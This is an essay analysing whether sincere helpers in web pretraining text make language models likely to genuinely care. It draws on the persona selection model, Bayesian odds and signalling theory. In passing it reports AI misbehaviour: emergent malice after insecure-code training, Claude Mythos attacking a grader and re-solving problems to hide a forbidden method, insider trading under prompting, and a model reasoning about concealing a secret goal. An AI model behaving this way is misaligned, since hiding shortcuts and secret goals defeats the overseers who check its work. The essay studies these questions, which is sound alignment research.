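# Do sincere helpers in web text make language models likely to care?

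## How a model could inherit a helpful character from web text

A large language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models, which learn largely from text that people wrote for one another on the web. In some of that text, strangers help strangers. One optimistic argument in AI safety is that a model that has learned from many sincere helpers may end up simulating a sincere helper when its developers train it to be helpful. The argument depends on how developers build these models, on a theory of what an assistant's character is, and on what it means to help sincerely.

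### From crawled pages to an assistant

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers give the model a document up to some point, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The developers then adjust the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, the model is a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token xᵢ, given all the tokens before it. Developers repeat this procedure over trillions of tokens, and helpfulness is not part of it.

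Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) report in *Organize the Web* that leading models are pretrained overwhelmingly on crawled web text, which open research projects usually take from the Common Crawl foundation. Developers built early corpora from named sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and collections of books. As they needed more data, they began using the whole crawl, minus duplicates and the pages their filters reject. They still add hand-picked sites such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, but these make up a small share of the text. The proportion of helpful text a model sees therefore depends mostly on what the web contains and what the filters remove, rather than on anyone's decision about how much to include.

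Pretraining produces a base model, which may continue a question with an answer, more questions, or the footer of a web page. Post-training turns this model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" so that the replies they prefer become more probable. They usually start with good examples for the model to imitate, then use comparisons between better and worse replies and reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well. Many developers add a stage between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any such intermediate phase, typically with more specialised data than pretraining, such as mathematics, code, or text in the form of instructions.

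The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 family of models, which gives an idea of how pretraining and post-training compare in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining on 100 billion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion for post-training, so pretraining used roughly 130 times as many. The gap in time is much smaller. For the larger model, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, since post-training comes last and aims directly at how the Assistant behaves. The stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining, so the model was trained on text in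 an assistant's style before post-training began.

### What a forum thread teaches

A model can learn about people by learning to predict the next word. In an invented thread on a home-repair forum, a woman writes that her boiler keeps losing pressure. One man asks whether the valve underneath drips, and she says it does. A second man tells her that boilers of that age are never worth fixing and links to a shop. She asks them both what to do next. A model could produce a plausible reply from grammar and plumbing vocabulary alone, but a good prediction depends on who is about to post. The first man will probably explain how to replace a valve, and the second will probably link to the shop again. Anything in the model that distinguishes the two men raises the probability it assigns to the true next token, so training favours it.

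Andreas (2022) made this argument in a general form in *Language Models as Agent Models*. People's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate, and they write text to carry it out. The model is trained only on the text, but representing the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions helps it predict what comes next.

Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each with ten statements and a single author. A third of the authors believed the statements on list A, a third believed those on list B, and the rest believed both, contradictions included. The articles had no author labels. Andreas trained a small network to predict the next statement. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth statement with 98% accuracy. If the two lists are equally long and do not overlap, this is about the best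 possible accuracy, because an author who believes both lists will sometimes draw all five statements from one of them. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for authors who believed only list A, the network wrote like one of them 89% of the time.

Real text is messier, and Andreas claims only that current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of what an author believes, wants and intends. Andreas describes, for example, a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted ratings with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence that prediction can teach a model something about attitudes. But reviewers write to express an attitude, while someone who answers a question about boilers seldom says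 why they chose to help.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set out a theory of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). They start from the characters that a base model learns to simulate, which they call personas. These include real people, fictional characters and robots from films. They credit the idea to Andreas, among others. They point out that a base model can already play a crude assistant if a developer gives it a page laid out as a dialogue and lets it fill in the Assistant's lines. One early prompt opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant was helpful. On their account, post-training refines that one persona, but the model is still simulating a character. A person chatting with Claude is dealing mainly with that character, somewhat as a reader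 deals with Hamlet.

*The persona selection model* states its account formally in terms of probability. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, which implicitly includes various hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude, or manipulative. Each post-training example is then evidence that adds weight to hypotheses that predicted the reply developers trained on and takes weight from those that predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so the Assistant can vary between conversations.

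The persona account helps explain some otherwise strange results. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A person who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so on this account the training favoured malicious versions of the Assistant. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user openly requested insecure code, the same code was no longer a sign of malice, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Studies of models' internal workings also support the account, as does *Story Imprinting* (2026), in which models trained on stories took on behaviours of the more assistant-like characters.

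Marks and colleagues write that they are "overall unsure" how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. On one view, the trained model is a neutral simulator, and any goals in the system belong to the Assistant. On the opposite view, the model has alien goals of its own and only playacts the Assistant. Between these views, post-training might build a simple mechanism that switches between personas to serve a goal that no single persona has, such as keeping users engaged.

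One of their experiments counts against the purest simulator view. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers (a dice problem) and one that it avoids (poisoning a city's water). They then had the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time, and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model showed no such bias over many variants of the test, so post-training had evidently changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's.

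Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, also raises doubt about whether the theory will continue to hold. Personas come from pretraining, so assistants with longer and more intensive post-training may become less persona-like, and post-training had already grown substantially during 2025. Marks and colleagues had not found that the theory's predictions got worse over that year. The theory is a reasonable working assumption, and the optimistic argument depends on it being roughly right. However, it does not settle which personas the Assistant draws on, and the corpus includes fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 as well as sincere helpers such as the man who knows about valves.

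### Helpers and their motives

Five kinds of web page, the helper genres, supply most of the characters that the optimistic argument relies on. On a question-and-answer forum, someone asks why a spreadsheet shows a date as 45291, and a stranger explains that the program stores dates as a count of days. Readers of a wiki write and correct a reference work together, as when an editor fixes the opening year of a railway bridge and adds the newspaper report that proves it. A tutorial explains a task step by step, such as restringing a guitar without snapping the thinnest string. In a support group, people with the same trouble write to each other, so a man who has slept badly since his divorce might hear from a woman whose nights got easier in the second month. In a mentoring thread, an experienced person advises a learner over time, as when a retired machinist looks at a beginner's photographs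 every weekend and suggests what to try next.

These genres do not exactly match the categories that researchers count. Wettig and colleagues sort web pages into 24 formats, including question-and-answer forums, tutorials and "knowledge articles". Their tutorials include cooking recipes but exclude a company's guides to its own products, and their knowledge articles include Wikipedia and neutral articles from any reputable publisher. Support groups and mentoring threads have no category of their own. Most presumably fall under "comment section", with the rest of Reddit and the comments on news stories.

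It is easier to establish what people write on these pages than why they write it. A sincere helper helps because they want the other person to be better off or to succeed. A performed helper gives help that looks the same but serves another end, such as sales, status or pay, and would stop or change if that end required it. The man with the shop link is easy to recognize as a performed helper, but a more skilful one would have explained the valve perfectly and put the link in his signature.

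Philosophers make nearly the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry describes behaviour as altruistic when it is motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. According to the encyclopedia's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, both sides of the dispute over whether altruism exists agree that people often help, but they disagree over whether a helper ever desires another person's well-being for its own sake. A driver who slows down near children both because she cares about them and because she fears prosecution is still acting altruistically. By that standard, a forum member who enjoys both helping people and collecting reputation points is a sincere helper, at least in part.

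Genuine care demands more than sincerity, because it is a motive aimed at the other person's good that continues when helping is hard or unobserved. Someone can sincerely wish a stranger well while typing an answer, yet have no patience left when the stranger comes back confused for the fifth time. The *Altruism* entry draws a related distinction between a weak sense, in which the other person's benefit is at least part of the motive, and a strong sense, in which the helper expects to end up worse off and helps anyway. Genuine care is the kind worth having for AI safety, because good will that lapses when nobody is checking gives little protection.

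Caring about the person who asked is also easy to confuse with wanting the answer to be correct. Suppose a student asks how to make a spreadsheet total her spending by month, and the most popular answer contains an error. A man notices, writes a careful correction and defends it against two objections. The student then posts that she has given up and borrowed her sister's spreadsheet, which works fine. Someone who cared about her would be content, but he is still bothered because the wrong answer is still at the top of the page. He was sincere and may well have been useful, but his concern was for the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of devotion that is not altruism, in which a student devoted to James Joyce's *Ulysses* wants it to have readers who understand it, for the sake of the novel rather than the readers.

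### Prior odds

The optimistic argument is at bottom a claim about probabilities, and Bayes' rule in its odds form is the shortest way to write it. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives, is:

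posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Let the first hypothesis be that the Assistant is a sincere helper and the second that it is a performed one. With made-up numbers:

3:1 × 2 = 6:1

If those are the only two possibilities, the probability of sincerity has gone from 75% to about 86%.

A likelihood ratio of 2 is too high for much of post-training. Developers reinforce replies that are helpful, accurate and thoughtful, and a competent performed helper would give such replies too. Where both characters would write the same reply, the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Training on those replies confirms that the Assistant helps, but doesn't change the odds pretraining set on why it helps. Andreas's encyclopedia was an easier case. If its two lists are equally long and share no statements, each further statement from list A doubles the odds that the author believes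 only list A rather than both.

So the prior, the weight that the model gives to each hypothesis about the Assistant before post-training, matters a good deal. It comes from the corpus, but it need not match how often each kind of character appears there. The open questions are therefore how large the helper genres are and how much of the optimistic argument depends on them.

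## The case that people who write helpful text mostly mean it

If much of post-training leaves the odds on the Assistant's motives where pretraining put them, an optimist needs a reason to think that pretraining put them somewhere good. The helper genres may supply one. At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. A model that predicts what a helper will write next has to represent what the helper is trying to achieve.
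2. Most people who help strangers online want those strangers to succeed.
3. Text by such people is plentiful in the pretraining corpus, or else it is the text that most resembles an assistant's dialogue with a user.
4. Post-training starts from the prior over characters that this text produces.
5. The rewards that developers apply later do not overturn that prior.

If all five premises hold, the Assistant is probably a sincere helper. To conclude that it genuinely cares, an optimist needs a stronger second premise, about people who keep helping when it is hard.

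This argument is a reconstruction, because optimists have argued from human text in general rather than from helpful text in particular. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) mentions no forum, wiki or support group, and the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) mentions Reddit only as a place where people complain about taxes. But the broader argument supplies nearly all of premises 4 and 5.

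### From human values to human characters

In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked whether advanced AI might turn out well without any breakthrough in alignment. He argued that a system trained only to predict the world will form concepts such as "tree", because they summarise much detail that hardly matters from a distance. If "human values" is a concept of the same sort, developers would only have to make the concept the system had already formed an agent's goal, without defining it themselves. Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance of working.

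*Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default*, an essay written after GPT-4 appeared, raised the figure to about 30%. Wentworth had imagined an agent that consults a separate model of the world and could take any concept in it, such as trees, as a goal. The essay argues that in a chatbot, simulated characters do most of the reasoning, and that the model learned these characters from people. Many people in the training text act on human values, and almost none want to maximise the number of trees. The developer therefore has to pick a character rather than locate a concept. The essay concedes that this fails if the underlying model, rather than the character, becomes the agent.

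The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope became similarly optimistic by arguing against the reasons for expecting AI to have bad motives. One reader summarizes Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) as saying that training on human writing helps keep AI systems within the small range of possible minds that humans occupy. Later that year the two wrote *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), quotes their remark that most people are "reasonably pro-social", which is close to premise 2. But Belrose and Pope were writing about how well child-rearing works, and they added that lots of people are selfish when they can get away with it. Such people could well perform helpfulness without meaning it. Byrnes also attributes human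 kindness mostly to evolution, through innate drives that nobody has yet specified. A language model has no such drives, so any kindness it acquires from people has to come through their text.

Belrose and Pope also argued that values must be fairly simple, since children learn them within a few years. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, answered that knowing what humans want does not make an AI care about it. Persona selection offers a reply to this objection. A model that simulates a kind person has to produce what someone who cares would do, so the character both knows what people want and cares about it, even if the model itself does not care. The Cosmos Institute raises the worry that an actor who plays saints and villains equally well is not a saint, and answers that a simulator of human life has at least absorbed the norms that post-training needs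 to work with. That is a reasonable answer for premise 4, but it leaves open which character the model will play.

### A benign prior

Garriga-Alonso was more confident in a November 2025 essay, arguing that models learn good and bad from pretraining and that further training "quickly pushes them into the good attractor". That month Garriga-Alonso also debated Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who expects the range of likely characters to change as models become more capable. Garriga-Alonso described a "benign prior" that only a great deal of selection could overcome. On this view, reinforcement learning selects only a little for bad motives, and pretraining text contains hardly any examples of a misaligned superintelligence for a model to imitate.

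Much of the evidence in the essay concerns obedience. In one test, a model playing a stock trader was put under pressure to trade on inside information. It did so nearly 0% of the time when the system prompt strongly discouraged it, and nearly 100% of the time when the prompt strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso takes this as confirmation that models try to do what people intend. It is weaker evidence that they care, because a trader who cared about the people on the other side of the trade would presumably not start cheating them almost every time just because the boss approved.

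In an April 2026 essay, the Cosmos Institute makes the more modest claim that models can be expected to be partially aligned by default. It argues that they absorb a "normative prior" from text, meaning a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how ideas like help and harm relate. It also says that models inherit "all of us" rather than the best of us, and gives Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as an example. In testing, Mythos attacked an automated grader that had rejected its work. In rare cases it reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The Cosmos Institute sees these as the failings of a desperate professional, and so as evidence that the model's habits come from people.

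Models may well have learned from human text to hide shortcuts from the people checking their work, but that would weaken the optimist's case. A professional who hides shortcuts this way is only performing helpfulness, and human text would have to contain enough such people to influence models.

### Quantity and resemblance

Premise 3 contains two independent claims. The first, the quantity version, is that sincere helpers shape the Assistant because there are so many of them. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* gives the clearest statement of the rule that the prior probability of a character having a trait depends on how often the trait occurred among the agents who produced the training data. If one writer in five were a sincere helper, a character drawn at random would have a one in five chance of being one. Whether this version works therefore depends on the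 measured shares of the helper genres. If only frequency matters, an advertisement or a considerate letter in a novel counts as much as a forum answer, so the helper genres are less special than they first appear.

The resemblance version starts from the fact that developers do not draw a character at random. They condition the model, as Marks and colleagues put it, on a dialogue, so what matters is who usually writes the answers on pages like that. In symbols, where H means that a passage comes from a helper genre and D means that it looks like an assistant's dialogue:

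P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helper genres make up 2% of a corpus, that half of their passages look like a question with a direct answer, and that only 0.5% of other passages do. Out of 10,000 passages, 200 come from helper genres, and 100 of those look like a question with a direct answer. Only 49 of the other 9,800 do. The helper genres then supply about two-thirds of the passages that look this way, so the resemblance version can hold even if these genres are a small share of the corpus. It can't hold if the share is too small. At 0.2% of the corpus, with everything else the same, the helper genres would supply only about a sixth.

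The calculation also depends on what other text resembles an assistant at work. Customer-service chats resemble it at least as much as forum threads do. The agent is polite, answers every message and never asks for anything in return, but is paid. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that the internal direction marking the Assistant also exists in pretrained models, where it promotes helpful characters such as consultants and coaches, many of whom charge for their time. The resemblance version therefore gives less weight to the size of the helper genres and more to the motives of everyone who writes in a helpful style.

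### Selection and reward

Premise 4 requires post-training to choose among characters the model already has. The Cosmos Institute cites a March 2026 comparison of base models and their post-trained counterparts on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where players could reciprocate or retaliate, base models predicted people's choices better by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. In one-round games, the post-trained models did better. This fits the idea that post-training narrows a wide human repertoire, although a model that had learned wholly new habits might also predict people worse. Marks and colleagues have more direct evidence from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features, each standing for something like a concept. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the post-trained version, so the model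 seems to keep most of its concepts.

As for premise 5, a footnote in Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) gives the mathematical reason for hope. Developers often combine reward with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, called a KL penalty. The best policy under that combination is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

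where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The same formula shows how reward can override the prior. If β is 0.2, scoring one point more than a rival reply multiplies a reply's odds against it by e⁵, or about 150. If the higher-scoring reply were dishonest, that would overturn a starting preference of 10 to 1 for the honest one. The preference would survive if the sincere and the performed helper wrote the same thing, because they would then earn the same reward. Premise 5 is therefore safest where graders cannot tell the two apart, and weakest where a shortcut scores better than honest work, as when a program can pass its tests without solving the problem.

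Some evidence suggests that the effects of pretraining last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that post-training weakens the effects of what a model read about AI but does not remove them. The Cosmos Institute also cites a 2024 study in which models drifted back towards their pretraining behaviour once later training contradicted the post-training. But a model that drifts back returns to the whole mixture of human characters, so this supports the optimistic view only if sincere helpers already dominate the contexts an assistant works in.

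### Whether sincerity is the simpler explanation

Even without knowing how many helpers are sincere, an optimist could argue from parsimony that sincerity is the more probable explanation of helpful text. Suppose two men give the same faultless explanation of a leaking valve. One wants the boiler to work. The other wants to sell boilers, believes that good advice brings in customers, and has a rule for when to stop advising and start selling, so he takes longer to describe. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to describe a hypothesis with probability p, so each extra bit halves the probability. If the salesman's additional motive and rule took five bits, the sincere man would be 32 times as probable.

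Belrose and Pope make a related case against scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. They describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also favour functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. In the earlier *AI is easy to control*, they argued that training would dismantle the circuitry of a secret plot and reuse it for something that improves performance. Samin replied that training would put no pressure on the AI to drop a hidden goal if it pursues that goal by scoring well.

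Pretraining text includes many forum salesmen, whose aims are much more modest than a schemer's. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. In another example, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about concealing a secret goal. The model chose paperclips as the goal, decided that it could still be helpful while keeping the secret, and wrote an ordinary, helpful reply.

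The researchers' own wording called for a secret in that second case, so it is weak evidence of how often such characters appear without prompting. It does show that the model did not have to invent one from scratch. Marks and colleagues also cite work on features for secrecy and sycophancy, which respond strongly to human text showing those traits. When researchers artificially strengthened these features, the Assistant began to show the same traits.

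This greatly weakens the parsimony argument. A model that starts blank would need much more complexity to represent the second motive and the rule for defecting, but a pretrained model already represents both. It needs extra information only to pick out the double-minded character from the rest, and how much depends on how common he is. If one in four of the people who write such answers is selling something, picking out a salesman takes two bits, which is just another way of stating that frequency. Belrose and Pope themselves make this point against people who think schemers are simpler than honest AIs. They write that if the code is efficient, "simplicity is simply another word for likelihood". Their point also applies to the claim that the nice character is simpler.

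Performed helpers also come in many kinds. If there were ten kinds, each an eighth as probable as the sincere helper, a performed helper of some kind would be more likely than a sincere one, by 10 to 8. The sincere helper is also not quite as simple as he looks, since real ones get tired or bored, and so have reasons to stop too.

Parsimony still counts somewhat against characters who only perform helpfulness and would sometimes give themselves away. A character might, for example, slip a sales link into one in every hundred replies. If post-training consisted of 1,000 independent replies without a link, and the model updated on them by Bayes' rule, the odds of this character relative to one who never adds links would fall by a factor of about 23,000. The remaining salespeople would be those whose rule for adding links never applied during training. Such an exact rule is probably rare among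 real salespeople.

A helper who wants approval would have no reason to defect during post-training, because post-training rewards what graders approve of. This type of helper is familiar from sites where users vote on posts. The replies graders preferred would fit this character as well as they fit a sincere helper, and better wherever the graders liked flattery more than the truth.

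## The case that online help is too cheap to show care

The first rival to the optimistic argument starts from the fact that volunteers on the web, like an Assistant in post-training, can help for approval as well as out of care. An answer to a question about a boiler might take ten minutes to write and may earn its author thanks, reputation points or a customer, so someone who only wanted those rewards would write it too. Even a million such answers are weak evidence of why people wrote them, and a model could learn to predict them very well without learning anything about care.

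According to this objection, helpers' text can't show whether they are sincere. If so, the optimist's first premise is doubtful, because a model could predict what helpers write without representing what they really want. The second premise, that most helpers want strangers to succeed, may still be true, but helpful text would not be a reason to believe it.

### When behaviour reveals a motive

Economists use signalling theory to study when someone's visible behaviour reveals a fact that only they know. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. In a simple version, half the workers produce 2 units of value and half produce 1. Education does not make them more productive, but a course of length y takes a poor worker y units of effort and a good worker y/2.

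If the employer pays 2 to anyone who has completed a course of length 1.5, and 1 to everyone else, a poor worker who takes the course is left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he does better to skip it and earn 1. A good worker is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she takes it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, which economists call separating. If the required course is only 0.4 long, and the employer pays everyone who completes it the average value of 1.5, a poor worker is left with 1.1 and a good one with 1.3. Both amounts are more than the 1 they would get without the course, so everyone takes it, and the employer can't use the certificate to tell them apart. Economists call this pooling.

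A signal can separate people only if it costs less to those who have the hidden quality. Spence counts time as a cost, and adds that people who acquire an education need not think of themselves as signalling. That fits forums, where few people answer questions to prove they are kind. Ten minutes may well feel shorter to someone who enjoys helping, so an answer costs sincere helpers a little less than it costs people who only act helpful. The reward for answering can easily outweigh that difference. Spence warned that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. An online answer can be productive in the same way, for example when it brings a plumber a week's work.

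Economists call messages that take no money or effort to send "cheap talk", and analyse them separately from other signals. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver whose decision affects them both. The sender ends up reporting only which of several ranges the truth falls into. The closer the two parties' interests are, the more the receiver can learn from the messages. A salesman who profits from replacing slightly too many boilers might be believable when he sorts them into "fine for now" and "on its way out", but not when he names the exact month one will fail.

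Cheap talk conveys nothing when the sender wants the receiver to do the same thing whatever the truth is (Wolitzky, *Cheap Talk*, 2024). "Happy to help!" comes close to this case, since sincere and insincere helpers both want people to think they are kind.

Advice about a valve is different, because the woman with the boiler can check whether it holds its pressure afterwards. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a family of models in which claims are verifiable, so people can withhold facts but cannot lie. Technical help is often like this. A helper who performs care to win customers has to give advice that works. He can mainly choose what to leave out, such as the fact that a new washer would have been enough. Omissions are hard to spot in a single answer, so even accurate advice can hide his motive.

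The objection shouldn't be extended to all ordinary talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that such talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads to efficient outcomes. In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, people conveyed less information as their interests diverged, as Sobel and Crawford predicted, but consistently more than the theory allows. This is mildly encouraging for the optimist, since people seem to be more candid than self-interest would make them. However, the players were reporting a fact about the game rather than their reasons for being helpful.

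### One answer, ten answers and three evenings

Some made-up numbers show how little a cheap answer is worth as evidence. Take prior odds of 2:1 that a forum member is sincere. A sincere member writes a helpful answer with probability 0.9 and a performed helper with probability 0.8, since both usually have a reason to. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so

2:1 × 1.125 = 2.25:1

and the probability of sincerity rises from about 67% to 69%.

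Multiplying the odds by 1.125 for each helpful answer is right only if the answers are independent once the motive is fixed. Ten independent answers would multiply the odds by about 3.2, bringing them to roughly 6.5:1. But answers from one person following a steady strategy are not independent. A salesman who has decided to build a reputation before selling anything writes his tenth answer for the same reason as his first. In the extreme case, 90% of sincere helpers and 80% of performing ones always answer helpfully, and the rest never do. Ten helpful answers are then exactly as probable as one under either motive, so together they multiply the odds by only 1.125.

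Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled this kind of patience. Someone whose motives are uncertain can become credible by consistently giving accurate information or performing useful services. In some situations, they then benefit from exploiting that trust. A long record of good answers could therefore come from a friend or from a salesman who hasn't yet tried to sell anything.

Help that takes a lot of time and effort can be much better evidence of sincerity. Suppose a woman's hard drive is failing with all her photographs on it, and a stranger spends three evenings helping her recover them, long after everyone else has stopped reading the thread. If a sincere helper would do this with probability 0.3 and someone only pretending to care would do it with probability 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds that the helper is sincere then rise from 2:1 to 12:1, a probability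 of about 92%.

Effort alone does not produce this result. If the stranger ran a data-recovery business and hoped for a testimonial, a helper who was only performing care might do the same thing with probability 0.25, and the ratio would be only 1.2. When someone has the chance to give that much help and doesn't, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.95, or about 0.74, and the odds of sincerity fall from 2:1 to about 1.5:1. Most people who answer a question online never come back to it, which is slight evidence against the optimist in cases where they had a chance to do more.

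### What prediction can pick up

In pretraining, a model gains from working out a writer's motive only if this improves its predictions. If s is the probability that the writer is sincere, given the text so far, then

p(next text) = s × p(next text | sincere) + (1 − s) × p(next text | performed)

When both motives lead to the same text, the two conditional probabilities are equal, so s has no effect on the prediction. The model's prediction loss, its penalty for giving the true next token a low probability, is then the same whether s is 0.99 or 0.01.

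Research on how models track hidden causes supports this point but limits it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on sequences from simple random processes with a few hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence would assign a probability to each hidden state, and together these probabilities form a "belief state". The researchers could read these belief states off the networks' internal activity. They note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same data, and they expect a network to learn a minimal one. By that reasoning, a model would not need to represent two motives where one would predict all the text equally well.

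But different motives need not produce different text straight away. One of the processes generates two random bits, then a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next bit but different ones for later bits. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the ideal belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.31 for next-bit predictions. So if a salesman's first five posts are just like a sincere helper's and his sixth contains a link, a good predictor has reason to allow for both motives from the start. These were toy processes, though, with at most five hidden states and three kinds of token.

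*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real writing. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions, switching about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a small new model only on this text. A simple classifier that read the new model's internal state identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. A comparison model trained on un-nudged text also beat chance, so some of the accuracy came from ordinary features of language.

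Each token in this experiment carried only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, enough to multiply the odds by roughly 1.05 to 1.1. A whole helpful answer in the example above multiplies them by 1.125, only slightly more than one of those tokens. Models can evidently learn from weak evidence if it recurs often enough, and Jerpelea made it recur at every token. It is an open question whether motives affect ordinary word choice that regularly, though it would be a little surprising if the man with the shop link wrote exactly like the man without one.

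### Text that separates the motives

A formula that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, take from cognitive science shows where motives should become visible. A speaker weighs the listener's reward against their own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. Suppose repairing the valve is worth 10 to the woman with the boiler and 5 to the man advising her, while a new boiler is worth 2 to her and 4 to him. He will recommend the repair whatever his λ. If the new boiler is worth 20 to him instead of 4, he will recommend it whenever λ is below about 0.65. His choice reveals his benevolence only when their interests conflict.

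Web text includes several kinds of passage in which they do conflict, as well as some in which people simply explain what they are up to:

- Someone keeps helping after the reward has gone. The site has awarded its points and the thread has sunk out of sight, but when the leak comes back a month later, so does the man who explained the valve.
- Someone admits a mistake. The author of an answer with 200 votes adds a line at the top telling readers that it is wrong and that they should use the one below.
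- Someone gives unwelcome advice. A beginner hopes to hear that her novel is ready to send out, and a published writer tells her to cut the first hundred pages.
- Someone refers a customer to a rival. A man who sells boiler parts mentions that another shop has the valve for half his price.
- A performed helper speaks candidly elsewhere. On a marketing forum, a salesman explains that he always answers forty questions before he posts his first link.

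Most of these signs of care have other explanations. The man who corrects his popular answer may care about the answer rather than its readers. Some critics like being harsh, and a seller who gives up a small sale may be hoping for a large one. Spence's warning also applies, because once a forum's members start to admire people who admit mistakes, helpers who only pretend to care will admit theirs too. Help that continues after the reward has gone is probably the best evidence, because helpers have the least to gain from it.

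Candid talk works differently, because it describes in one document the motive behind friendly text in another. Models can make such connections. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although they had never trained it on examples of Pangolin doing so. A model could similarly learn from marketers that some generous answers are meant to lead to a sale.

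Sincere helpers also explain their motives online, but people can say publicly that they love helping others whether or not it is true. A marketer who admits to other marketers that his generosity is a tactic is easier to believe, because the admission does not flatter him. The most credible statements about motives in the corpus may therefore be the cynical ones. That would weaken the case that sincere helpers in web text make language models likely to care, even if cynics are rare.

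People routinely take a speaker's motives into account. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a finding that the public trusts research less after learning that it was privately funded. Wu and colleagues tested whether models do the same. In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image and then saw another player's estimate. Like human players, they revised their own estimates more if they had "spied" the other player's real answer than if that player had offered the estimate as advice.

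In a second experiment, models judged recommendations from people who varied in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to gain. When models didn't use step-by-step reasoning, their judgments had a correlation above 0.9 with people's. But on 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, the models' correlation with the ideal judgments was below 0.2. Prompts that drew attention to intentions and incentives raised this correlation. So these models could take motives into account to some extent, but often failed to do so with the kind of messy text that is common on the web. The experiments tested finished assistants, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model learns about helpers in pretraining.

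### How far the objection reaches

An optimist can reply that uninformative help leaves our prior belief about helpers' motives unchanged. Anyone with independent evidence that most volunteers mean well, such as studies of why people answer questions, can therefore still believe it.

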